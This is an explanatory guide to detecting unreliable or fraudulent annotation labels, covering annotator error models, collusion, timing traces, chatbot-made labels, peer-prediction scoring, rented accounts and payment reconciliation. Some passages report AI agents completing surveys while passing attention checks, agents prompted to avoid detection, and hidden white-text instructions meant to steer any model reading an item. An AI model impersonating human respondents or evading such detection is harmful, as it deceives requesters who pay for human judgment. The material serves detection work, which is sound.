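A few swapped pairs can give strong evidence that an annotator is choosing by position. At a 68% repeat rate, an honest annotator would reverse all five preferences in a set of five only about once in 300 times. A slight lean to one side is weaker evidence, since people without a strong view may well favour the first answer they read. Catching someone who always picks the longer answer requires gold items in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

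### Estimating each annotator's errors

If several people label every item, a requester can estimate how reliable each of them is without knowing the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979) set out the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. The method estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of how often they choose each label for each true label. When the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless", two numbers describe the whole matrix. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the annotator labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless items they label harmless.

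Nobody knows the true labels at the start, so the method alternates between guessing them and estimating the matrices:

1. Use the votes as a first guess. If four of five annotators chose "harmful", treat the item as 80% likely to be harmful.
2. Estimate each annotator's matrix from those guesses. The item above counts as 0.8 of a harmful item and 0.2 of a harmless one. Estimate the overall share of harmful items, p, in the same way.
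3. Recalculate the probability for each item, giving more weight to annotators whose labels have been more informative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. Let a_j be the probability that annotator j would give the label they gave if the item is harmful, and b_j the same probability if it is harmless. Then

P(harmful) = p·∏a_j / (p·∏a_j + (1 − p)·∏b_j)

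where ∏ means multiplying across the annotators who labelled the item. Suppose half of all items are harmful, one annotator has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and two others guess, with 0.5 for each. The good annotator chooses "harmful" and the guessers choose "harmless". The majority says harmless, but the formula gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), a 90% probability that the item is harmful. The guessers' factors are the same on both sides and cancel.

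They cancel for anyone whose labels have nothing to do with the items. Suppose an annotator chooses "harmful" with probability q whatever the truth is. Their sensitivity is q and their specificity is 1 − q, so

sensitivity + specificity − 1 = q + (1 − q) − 1 = 0

| Annotator (invented figures) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
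| Always chooses "harmless" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has the two buttons reversed | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

This measure is much better than plain accuracy when one label is rare. If 95% of messages are harmless, an annotator who always chooses "harmless" has 95% accuracy but scores zero on this measure.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, square the sum to get a spammer score for binary labels, which is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect annotator. The careful annotator and the one with reversed buttons therefore both score 0.49. This works for cleaning data, because a requester can flip reversed labels back, but an investigator should keep the sign of the original sum, since a strongly negative value needs an explanation.

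MACE, which Hovy and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, models a bad annotator more simply. On each item, the annotator either gives the true label, with probability θ, or ignores the item and labels it by personal habit, such as choosing "harmless" most of the time. If the habit produces "harmful" with probability h, sensitivity is θ + (1 − θ)h and specificity is θ + (1 − θ)(1 − h). Their sum minus 1 is θ. For binary labels, MACE and the spammer score therefore measure nearly the same thing, so agreement between them shouldn't count as two separate findings.

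All of these estimates are rough when an annotator has labeled few items. Someone who tosses a coin on 15 harmful and 15 harmless items has an expected sum of zero, but the standard error is about 0.18, so a result of 0.3 wouldn't be surprising. If only 5% of items are harmful, 30 labels will include one or two harmful items, too few to estimate sensitivity.

### When most labels are false

A more serious weakness of all three methods is that they estimate the true labels from agreement between annotators. They assume that annotators' errors are independent given the true label, and therefore that annotators who often agree are probably right.

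Suppose three of the five annotators on every item agree in a private chat to give the same arbitrary label, and the other two work honestly. The colluders win every vote, so in step 2 they appear to have perfect sensitivity and specificity, while the honest annotators match the "true" label only half the time and score about zero. Step 3 then gives the colluders even more weight. The calculation settles on the wrong answer, and a requester who removes the lowest scorers will remove the two honest annotators.

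Colluders can do this even if they are a minority of the workforce, as long as they are a majority on the items they share. They don't need to communicate either. If most annotators follow the same shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer, the model will learn the shortcut as the truth. Random clicking is less harmful. With two honest annotators who are right 90% of the time and three who guess at random, the majority is still right on about 80% of items with two options. With enough items, the model can identify the honest pair because they agree more often than chance. With few items it may not, and the pattern weakens as the number of guessers grows.

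Adding some gold items to the calculation may not correct it. If gold items make up a tenth of the total, colluders who get half of them right still appear to be right on about 95% of all items, because the model treats their labels on the rest as correct. Estimating each annotator's matrix from gold items alone and then applying it to the other items is safer. Running the pairwise copying tests first also helps, because they check for the dependence between annotators that these models assume is absent.

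With preference labels, an honest annotator can also get a low score for having different tastes from the group, such as disliking long answers when the others like them.

### Time, scrolling and edits

Labelling software can record how an annotator worked as well as the labels they chose. These working traces include the time between opening an item and submitting a label, scrolling, changes to the written justification, and total hours worked. Unlike the models above, they don't depend on what other annotators chose, so they can still be useful when most labels are false.

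The simplest check is reading time. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt and its two answers contain 900 words and that an annotator reads 240 words a minute:

900 / 240 = 3.75 minutes, or 225 seconds

If the label arrives after 20 seconds, the annotator would have had to read 2,700 words a minute, more than 11 times the assumed speed. They almost certainly didn't read everything on the screen.

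An annotator who submits a label quickly may still have judged the item properly. One answer might have been empty or in the wrong language, which anyone can see in a few seconds. The two answers might share most of their text, or the prompt might continue a conversation the annotator had already read. Software can also restart the timer when a page reloads, so the log omits any reading done before the reload. An investigator should check the item and the raw log before treating a short time as suspicious.

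A pattern across many items is much more informative than a single time. At 240 words per minute, items of 300, 900 and 1,500 words take 75, 225 and 375 seconds to read. Honest times will vary a lot around those figures but should generally rise with length. If someone consistently takes about 20 seconds on all three kinds of item, the usual innocent explanations become hard to believe. A random delay before each submission would defeat a minimum-time rule, but the times still wouldn't rise with length.

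Total hours are another check. An annotator who submits 400 labels on 900-word items in one day would need 25 hours to read them all at 240 words a minute. Either the annotator didn't read most of the items or more than one person used the account.

Scroll logs can show that part of an answer never appeared on the screen. If two long answers need three screens and the log contains no scrolling, the annotator probably didn't see the end of either. A large monitor, a zoomed-out page or a screen reader could also explain the lack of scrolling, as could a log that failed to record scrolling by keyboard. Edits are harder to interpret. A 40-word justification pasted all at once might come from another item, but many people write in a separate document and paste the result.

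Long times are weak evidence of care, because anyone can leave a page open and do something else. Stricter monitoring is meant to catch this, but it can burden workers. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, Scale AI workers said they were constantly monitored through Hubstaff, a program that could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A source at Scale replied that the company used it to pay people accurately and not to "actively monitor" them. Investigators can still check records kept for pay against invoices.

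Time limits can also cause the carelessness they are supposed to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people under pressure rely on superficial features of an answer. They recommend setting realistic time allowances, paying in a way that doesn't penalise careful work, and reviewing unusually fast labels before excluding them.

### Inconsistent ratings and missing opinions

Removing annotators who look inconsistent can change the majority verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the more inconsistent annotators, 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped. This result comes only from PluriHarms, whose harm ratings run from 0 to 100.

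They began by having three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each annotator with at least five ratings in a theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same annotator's ratings

A low ratio means that the annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means that grouping the prompts by theme makes no difference. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with a rating of 50 dividing harmless from harmful.

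The 18.6% figure is less certain than it looks. An appendix to the paper lists 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but doesn't explain how these counts relate to the percentage. Using any smaller group would also change some close verdicts by chance. The paper's summary reports that filtering shifts average ratings by 13 points, but the results section reports 13.2 points as the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would shift the average by only about half that gap.

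Annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65), so removing them raised the average. The researchers didn't test a reward model trained on the filtered ratings, so we don't know whether the stricter dataset is also better.

The ratio is also a doubtful test for fraud because it compares ratings of different prompts. A careful annotator might reasonably rate one privacy question at 5 and another at 95, while someone who invented ratings of about 80 for every privacy prompt and about 30 for every self-harm prompt would look consistent. Random numbers would produce a ratio near 1, but the annotators' ratios formed a continuous range, mostly below 1, rather than separating into a reliable group and a group near 1. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted very little of the variation.

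The subject of the conversations gives another reason to suspect that some people contradicted themselves because they had no opinion. Of the 44 contradictory PRISM cases, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed all 18 involving greetings and similar exchanges to people having no opinion, but none of the 18 involving taste, values or open-ended tasks. People who invented their ratings would have little reason to contradict themselves in ways that depended on the subject. However, the researchers relied partly on the subject when deciding which cases to attribute to a lack of opinion.

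PluriHarms gives a rough estimate of how often people who pass attention checks contradict themselves. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. If someone entered random numbers from 0 to 100, about 49% of the pairs would differ by that much. One such contradiction therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 3 in favour of random entry, assuming the two prompts really were equivalent.

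An annotator with no opinion may still have read the item, in which case the label is of little use for training but isn't invented. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding an "unsure" button, without penalising its use, so that such annotators can decline to choose. For labels already collected, clear gold items help to distinguish annotators who had no opinion from those who picked at random. Someone with no view on which greeting is friendlier will still reject a reply to the wrong question, while someone who picks at random will reject it only about half the time.

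## Labels made by a language model or by someone other than the named annotator

Gold items and repeated items detect people who guess, but they rarely detect someone who shows each item to a chatbot and enters its choice. The chatbot will usually reject a reply to the wrong question and mostly make the same choice when shown a pair again. Its labels also tend to match the majority's, so Dawid and Skene's method will rate the annotator as reliable.

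Fast completion is also a poor sign that someone used a model. In Xu and Malkin's online survey about drones and privacy (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026), the respondents they suspected of using a model took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that people who use chatbots finish suspiciously early.

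Some of these people are careless in other ways. On a multiple-choice question that tested whether respondents had read a paragraph, only 67.4% of the suspected group answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. All three chatbots that the researchers tried answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin think the suspected respondents used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. Gold items are therefore still worth including, but a correct answer doesn't show who or what chose it.

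### What the requester loses

A requester pays vendors for human labels because it wants to know what people prefer. If it wanted a model's opinion, it could run the model itself. In July 2025 Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, was advertising "100% human, ID-checked participants", according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). A reward model trained on model labels passed off as human learns the other model's preferences, including any biases such as favouring long answers.

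The requester also gets fewer opinions than it paid for. Five annotators who consult the same chatbot appear to agree independently, but together they supply roughly one judgment. A filter like Nvidia's will tend to keep those labels, as it does copied ones.

Xu and Malkin's survey suggests that using a language model can change the content of people's answers. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 29.6% of the respondents considered genuine wanted it deleted, compared with 11.1% of those suspected of using a language model. The suspected users' answers were also closer to one another in meaning. The two groups differed significantly on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions, and suspected users were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms.

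A serious weakness of these comparisons is that 41 of the 46 suspected respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, while nearly all of the other respondents came from Prolific. Some of the differences may therefore be due to the two workforces rather than to chatbot use.

### How many people use a model

The best-known early estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West. According to Xu and Malkin, the study used a classifier and keystroke logs to estimate that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarise text had a language model do it. The estimate doesn't carry over to preference labels, because a chatbot saves much less effort on a single click than on a summary.

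Xu and Malkin collected their own data in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, counting only passages of at least ten words. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least as often as there were written questions, and anyone who admitted using a language model. On the same five-minute survey, these criteria flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

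The samples were small. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is too wide for sampling error to explain. The researchers also couldn't independently confirm who had used a model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the Prolific respondents, so a few groups may have been running many of the Mechanical Turk accounts.

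Attempts to prevent model use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked a separate Prolific group to promise not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four to zero, too small a change to rule out chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting for another group, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence. More worryingly, the page recorded no keystrokes for 13.7% of that group, which suggests that they had altered or switched off the monitoring code.

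All of this concerns people who consult a chatbot, but a newer worry is software that does the whole task. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an AI agent Westwood built that completes surveys by itself. According to CloudResearch, another company that supplies survey respondents, the agent kept a consistent personality, wrote more simply when playing someone with less education, and passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials.

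Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of the reply's five authors declared ties to Prolific. The reply still has a point, because showing that an agent can complete surveys doesn't show that many agents are doing so.

The largest recent count is in a preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Verasight, a polling company that did well in the study, says the thirteenth was Mechanical Turk. CloudResearch says it has found fully autonomous agents in less than 0.1% of its own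 traffic.

Prolific funded the preprint and built the detection tool, and all three companies sell access to human respondents, so they benefit from low counts. The counts also leave out any agent that the tools miss. Prolific reports in Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that its tool separated 125 people from five agents, each run 25 times, without an error. Prolific's engineers had designed one of the five agents to avoid detection. Zero misses in 25 runs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11% for that agent, and provides little evidence about agents of other designs.

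Commercial agents were easier to spot, at least in February 2026. Xu and Malkin ran three of them on their survey 270 times. Google's Gemini refused every time, while Anthropic's Claude completed 35 surveys and Perplexity's agent completed 28. When the survey asked about AI use, 61 of these 63 responses reported it. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them refuse more often. Someone who wants to cheat would presumably choose a different agent or write a better prompt.

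None of these studies measured people who label data for AI developers. Such annotators may have more to lose than someone taking a five-minute survey, but they also do the same kind of task for hours. The internal documents on Scale AI's project for Google describe chatbot-written reasoning as a familiar problem. A requester would largely have to measure the rate in its own data.

### Why text detectors can't judge a bare choice

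Text detectors use statistical differences between human and machine writing, such as unusually predictable words. A preference label may be only the letter B, which looks the same whoever chose it. If a model chooses B on 55% of items and people choose it on 50%, the likelihood ratio for one B is 55/50, or 1.1, which is almost no evidence that a model chose it.

Working traces also help less when annotators only have to click. They never paste anything back, so the paste half of Xu and Malkin's copy-and-paste rule can't detect them. Someone who photographs the screen with a phone leaves no trace of copying either. In their survey, switching between browser tabs was a poor substitute signal because it missed many suspected language model users and flagged many other people.

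Written justifications contain more information, but they are usually short. Xu and Malkin cite one group of researchers who called automatic detectors completely unusable, and another who found even the best ones unreliable in realistic settings. Human readers did better in Xu and Malkin's own survey. Two raters agreed fairly well on which respondents had used a model, and the copy-and-paste and self-report rules had also flagged 80% of the people the raters suspected. The raters did not suspect 11 other people whom those rules had flagged.

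Even a correct detection of model-written text can mislead, because the annotator may still have chosen the label themselves. Schirra and colleagues, whom Xu and Malkin cite, interviewed 17 study participants who said they used models to polish their answers, not to create them. Similarly, an annotator might choose answer B after careful reading and then ask a chatbot to tidy the explanation.

An unexpected question sometimes identifies language model use better than a detector does. Xu and Malkin asked respondents whom they would most like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 people suspected of using a language model named a scientist or technologist (six chose Alan Turing), compared with only one of the other 153 respondents. These counts give a likelihood ratio of about 53, but it would probably be lower in a new sample, because the researchers noticed the pattern after reading the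 answers and the denominator depends on a single person. The question also stops working once cheats know about it.

A requester can also test a label that is only a choice by hiding an instruction in the item, for example in white text on a white background, that tells any model to choose the worse answer. Xu and Malkin mention reports that hidden instructions have worked in surveys, but they didn't test the method. Giving the model a screenshot would defeat it, and a blind annotator's screen reader might read the instruction aloud, so the requester would still need to follow up with an annotator who fails the test.

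### Measuring agreement beyond a model's labels

A simpler check is to run a popular model on the same items and flag annotators who match it too often, but this can also flag honest annotators, because they and a good model are both often right. Someone who clicks at random would match the model less often and so look less suspicious than an honest annotator.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, ask instead whether an annotator agrees with other people in ways that the model's labels can't explain. Their work belongs to a field called peer prediction, which scores people by comparing their answers with those of their peers when nobody knows the right answers. They call their score the conditioned correlated-agreement score. It works as follows:

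1. The requester has a model label the items and stores its labels, called Z.
2. It groups the items by Z. With two possible labels, one group contains the items where the model chose A, and the other those where it chose B.
3. For each item that annotator i labelled, the bonus item, it picks a random peer j who labelled the same item. If their labels agree, i gains a point.
4. It then picks a random penalty item from those that j labelled in the same group. If i's label on the bonus item agrees with j's label on the penalty item, i loses a point.
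5. It averages the results within each group, multiplies each average by the group's share of all items, and adds them up.

The penalty removes the reward for always choosing the most common label, because an annotator who does so agrees with peers about as often on penalty items as on bonus items.

With two labels, "agree" can simply mean "choose the same label". For longer scales, the method works out which pairs of labels count as agreement. For labels h and l within the group where Z = k, it calculates

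Δ(h, l | k) = P(i gives h and j gives l | Z = k) − P(i gives h | Z = k) × P(j gives l | Z = k)

If Δ is positive, the two labels occur together on the same item more often than chance would produce, and T(h, l, k) = 1. Otherwise T = 0. On a five-point scale, "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" might therefore count as agreement. Writing x(i, q) for annotator i's label on item q, and q′ for the penalty item, the score is

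S(i) = Σ_k P(Z = k) × average of [T(x(i, q), x(j, q), k) − T(x(i, q), x(j, q′), k)]

where the average covers all of i's items in group k. If everyone works honestly, the expected score is the sum of the positive Δ values in each group, weighted by P(Z = k). The paper equates it with a measure called total variation distance mutual information, whose printed formula adds up the absolute values of all the Δs. That total is exactly twice as large, because the positive and negative values in each group cancel, but the factor of two doesn't affect how annotators rank.

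### A worked example with two labels

Suppose, as an invented example, that within each group two honest annotators agree on the same item 75% of the time. Across different items in that group, their labels match 50% of the time. The expected score is

0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25

An annotator who copies Z always enters A within the group where the model chose A. An honest peer enters A on half of the bonus items and half of the penalty items, so the copier scores 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. Two copiers always agree on both the bonus item and the penalty item, so they also score zero.

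Without the grouping, the penalty item could be any item. If the model chose A on half of all items, two copiers would agree on every bonus item but on only half of the penalty items, and would score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, double the honest score.

The example so far assumes that the model's choice is unrelated to what people prefer. The table adds a second case where honest annotators choose the model's answer 70% of the time and still agree with each other on 75% of items.

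| Annotator and peer | Unrelated model, no grouping | Unrelated model, grouped by Z | 70% model, no grouping | 70% model, grouped by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| A copier and an honest annotator | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

An annotator's overall score is an average across peers, so it depends on how many of them copy. With the unrelated model and no grouping, copiers outscore honest annotators once copiers make up more than a third of the workforce. With the 70% model, they need only about a seventh. The ungrouped score is therefore easier to game when the model's labels match human labels more closely. Such a model also lowers honest annotators' score in the grouped version, from 0.25 to 0.17, because the method gives no credit for agreement that Z already explains.

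The score needs a fair number of labels from each person. In the first case, with one bonus and one penalty item per label, a cutoff halfway between 0 and 0.25 would misclassify about one in five honest annotators and one in five copiers after 20 labels each. After 180 labels, it would misclassify fewer than 1% of either group. Many of Nvidia's annotators gave only 20 or 30 labels.

### What the method assumes

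In practice a copier and the requester won't have identical model labels, because models vary their answers and the copier may use a different model. The mathematics therefore depends on how well Z approximates the labels that copiers enter. Zhang and colleagues also treat the items as independent draws from the same distribution, and estimate Δ as though all annotators were alike.

Their strongest guarantee covers every possible way of cheating, but it requires two conditions. Once Z is known, a copier's label must add almost no information about the true answer. Once both Z and the true answer are known, two copiers' labels must be almost independent of each other. The researchers tested closely related conditions and found that these generally fail. Two separate answers from the same model remain correlated even after allowing for a third.

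A weaker assumption protects against what they call naive strategies, in which the annotator judges some items honestly and, on the rest, copies a model or answers at random. It requires only that, after allowing for Z, two honest annotators agree with each other more than two copiers do, and more than a copier and an honest annotator do. In the worked example, someone who copies half of their labels would score about half as much as an honest colleague.

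The researchers checked this on two sets of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other contained 10,461 comparisons of two chatbot answers on a five-point scale, each judged by two ordinary annotators and two experts from Prolific. The researchers produced the machine labels with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma, Mistral and Phi).

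The weaker assumption held in almost every case, as long as the copier and the requester used the same model. The exception was the preference data with GPT-4. After allowing for Z, two GPT-4 labels had a correlation measure of 0.256, against 0.225 for two people. This exception matters because it involves the strongest model tested and the kind of data used to train reward models.

### How well it finds simulated cheats

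Nobody knows which annotators in a real dataset used a model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some annotators with cheats they had created. Up to 20% of the annotators became cheats who entered a model's label on every item, up to another 20% answered at random, and up to another 20% gave the most common label nine times out of ten. The researchers then compared five ways of scoring all the annotators, including Dawid and Skene's method and the same agreement score without grouping.

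The results use a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. These are the averages for the preference data:

| Model the cheats used | Dawid and Skene | Agreement score, no grouping | Agreement score, grouped by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
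| Gemma | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Phi | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Grouping makes a large difference only for GPT-4. For the weaker models, Dawid and Skene's older method does as well or better, probably because those models' labels often disagree with people's and so look like mistakes. GPT-4's labels look more human, so the older method treats them as reliable. Annotators who cheat today are likely to have access to models much stronger than GPT-4, so the GPT-4 row is the most relevant, and the lack of tests on newer models is an important gap.

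The new score is also steadier across trials with different mixtures of cheats using GPT-4. On the preference data, its 10th-percentile AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the other four methods. An AUC below 0.5 means that a method ranks cheats above honest annotators more often than not. On the toxic comments, grouping added only 0.01 or 0.02 to the average AUC with GPT-4.

With an AUC of 0.85, a randomly chosen cheat still scores higher than a randomly chosen honest annotator about 15% of the time. Some of the original annotators scored below the average cheat, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these annotators may have had difficult items or may have been cheating already. The score is a reasonable way to decide whose work to check first, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone.

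A requester doesn't have to label every item with a model. In most of the tests, labelling half of them was enough to beat the ungrouped score, and sometimes 20% was enough. A requester who doesn't know which model the annotators use can calculate each annotator's score once for each likely model and keep the lowest. An honest annotator should score well every time, while a copier should score badly when the requester tries the model they copied from. This worked in tests where cheats chose between two models. With a long list of candidate models, keeping the lowest of the noisy scores would presumably penalise some honest annotators too.

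Zhang and colleagues also tested a version for longer text on reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 numbers that recorded praise, criticism or silence on topics such as novelty. The method then removed whatever the review shared with a machine-written one and compared the remainder with other reviewers' reviews. This worked better than comparing the reviews directly, but the mathematical guarantees don't apply to this version.

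### Annotators who combine their judgment with a model's

The researchers concede that the method may fail against someone who bases their entry on both their own judgment and the model's label. Catching that could require checking many labels against known answers. In their example, two annotators each enter "no" only if they and their chatbot both say "no", and "yes" otherwise. If people are reliable when they say "no" and chatbots are reliable when they say "yes", the combined label can be easier to predict than either alone. For one set of numbers that fits their formula, honest work scores 0.28 and the combination scores 0.32.

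Zhang and colleagues call such strategies complex and impractical, and say they look more like malice than laziness. That seems too optimistic, because it takes very little effort for an annotator to combine the chatbot's judgment with their own by overruling it only when it looks clearly wrong. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the instructions. Nvidia's annotators were not allowed to use language models, but another requester might accept a second opinion if the annotator makes the final decision. The score can't distinguish permitted use from cheating.

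It also cannot help when a real person does honest work on somebody else's account, because those labels contain the human agreement it rewards.

### Sold and rented accounts

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in accounts on Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays according to where the annotator lives, so an account registered in Europe or North America earns much more than a Kenyan or Indian one. Some people buy such an account, and others rent one by doing the work and splitting the pay with the registered owner.

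The reporters posed as both kinds of customer. One used a Spanish name and phone number to join a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, where a man with a Kenyan number offered to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. He connected through a residential proxy, a service that made his traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. Outlier texted the Spanish phone and asked for photo identification, and the reporters stopped there. The man claimed to prepare ten such accounts every day.

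They also tried to buy an account and lost $100 to a seller who kept raising the price. Finally, they advertised for someone to work on an account for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya replied. One said the owner of a Canadian account was giving him 50%. Another claimed to manage a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

The sellers had reason to exaggerate, and the failed purchase shows that some offers are scams. AlgorithmWatch doesn't estimate how many Outlier accounts are used by someone other than the registered worker. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker numbers for sale. He found that many apparent bots in surveys were people in other countries who spoke little English.

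The person renting an account may be a good annotator. One of the Kenyans offered work in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and said that accounts were suspended for poor work. But if the requester asked for native Spanish speakers, a balanced sample of countries, or a particular person's professional opinion, it still hasn't received what it asked for. It also can't tell who has seen confidential material.

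### Identity checks and honest workers

Outlier collects a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details when someone signs up. It told AlgorithmWatch that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", without explaining what those are. Platforms in general can also record device details such as the browser version, screen size and time zone, and use them to look for accounts that share a computer.

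| Check | What it can establish | How an account trader gets round it | Honest worker who may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document and phone | A real person opened the account | The owner passes the check, then hands over the login | Someone whose papers show an old address |
| Location | Where the connection appears to be | A residential proxy | Someone who is travelling or uses a VPN for privacy |
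| Device | Whether several accounts share a computer | Separate browser profiles or computers | Family members who share a laptop |

The main weakness of the identity check is that it takes place before the work begins, so an account's owner can pass it and then let a renter do the work. Repeating the check at random during work would be more effective, but the owner could stay available to answer it, and annotators who do their own work would have to keep proving who they are.

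Outlier seems to have become stricter. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning significantly more people and investigating the Facebook groups. AlgorithmWatch has no figures on how many of those people had done nothing wrong. An automatic check could easily flag someone like the student by mistake, since an American passport and a German connection might look suspicious.

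Since most accounts are presumably genuine, even an accurate check can flag many honest people. For example, if 3% of accounts were rented and a check caught 80% of those but also flagged 2% of the rest, about 45% of the flagged people would be innocent. If the platform closes flagged accounts automatically, innocent annotators lose their income because they travelled or shared a computer. The platform could avoid much of that harm by pausing new tasks and asking for an explanation first, although honest annotators would still lose paid work during the pause.

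## Matching labels against task, session and payment records

A vendor can also invent labels without opening or renting an account, by adding rows to the file it delivers. Identity and device checks won't find those rows, because nobody logged in to make them. A requester can look for them by reconciliation, which means matching records that should describe the same events. A genuine label should correspond to an assignment the requester issued, a session in the labelling tool and, usually, a payment.

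### The accountant's three-way match

Businesses use this kind of check to avoid paying for goods that never arrived. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the US federal auditing office, describes the traditional version. Before paying, staff compared the invoice with the purchase order and the receiving report, which records what arrived. They checked the description, quantity, quality and unit price, and adjusted the invoice if it didn't match what the buyer had received and accepted.

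Averkamp's *What is the three-way match?* explains that the buyer prepares two of these three documents. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* requires the person who will use the goods to sign the receiving report. If a supplier delivered 90 boxes and billed for 100, someone at the university would have to sign for the missing ten before the supplier could be paid for them.

Services often get a weaker check. The US Department of Commerce's *Standard Accounts Payable Business Rules* don't require a receipt for services, and the office that ordered the work confirms delivery by approving the invoice. The University of Texas at El Paso's *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* requires only one receipt a year on contracts with recurring monthly charges. That may be enough for cleaning, since people notice a dirty office. If a finance department treats labelling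 the same way, it could pay for 10,000 labels after a project manager checks only that the file is about the right length.

A delivered file shows that the vendor sent rows, but not that anyone did the work. The session log is the closest equivalent of a receiving report.

| Labelling record | What it should show | Accounting equivalent | Usual custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments issued | The requester asked for this label | Purchase order | Requester |
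| Labels delivered | The vendor claims payment for this label | Invoice | Vendor |
| Sessions in the tool | The annotator's account opened the item and submitted a choice | Receiving report | Whoever runs the tool, often the vendor |
| Payments to annotators | Someone received money for the work | None | Vendor or payment company |
| Rows in the training set | The requester used this label | Stock record | Requester |

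### The procedure

1. The requester gives every assignment its own identifier before sending it out, and keeps the list. An assignment is one item shown to one annotator once, so an item that needs five labels has five identifiers. A planned repeat gets a new one.
2. The label, session entry, payment line and training row all carry that identifier unchanged.
3. Software puts the identifiers into one format and counts the rows and distinct identifiers in each set. A spreadsheet that turns 0041739 into 41739 could otherwise break thousands of matches.
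4. The software joins the sets on the identifier and keeps records that appear in only one of them (a full outer join). The more common inner join drops unmatched records, which are the ones the requester is looking for.
5. For matched records, the software compares the annotator, item, choice and time. If the label is A and the session recorded B, the requester has a mismatch.
6. Someone gives each mismatch a reason code, such as "browser sent it twice" or "tool outage", and notes the evidence. "Unexplained" has to be one of the codes, or people will pick whichever excuse fits best.
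7. A written rule determines which codes keep a label out of training.

The requester has to look for a session behind each delivered label and for a label behind each assignment. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence for auditors of American listed companies, distinguishes between existence (recorded transactions occurred) and completeness (the accounts include everything they should). The first search tests existence, and the second tests completeness and can reveal labels that someone removed.

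The session log should also record when the annotator opened each assignment and what they submitted. If it shows only that an annotator was logged in from nine to twelve, any label timestamped in those three hours will match, including an invented one.

### A worked ledger

The figures in this example are invented. A requester issues 10,000 assignments, and the vendor delivers and invoices 10,240 labels. Those labels contain 9,900 distinct assignment identifiers, all of them on the requester's list, and 9,650 of the identifiers have a matching session. Comparing totals gives

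10,240 − 10,000 = 240 labels too many

Matching the identifiers gives

10,240 − 9,900 = 340 repeated rows

10,000 − 9,900 = 100 assignments without a label

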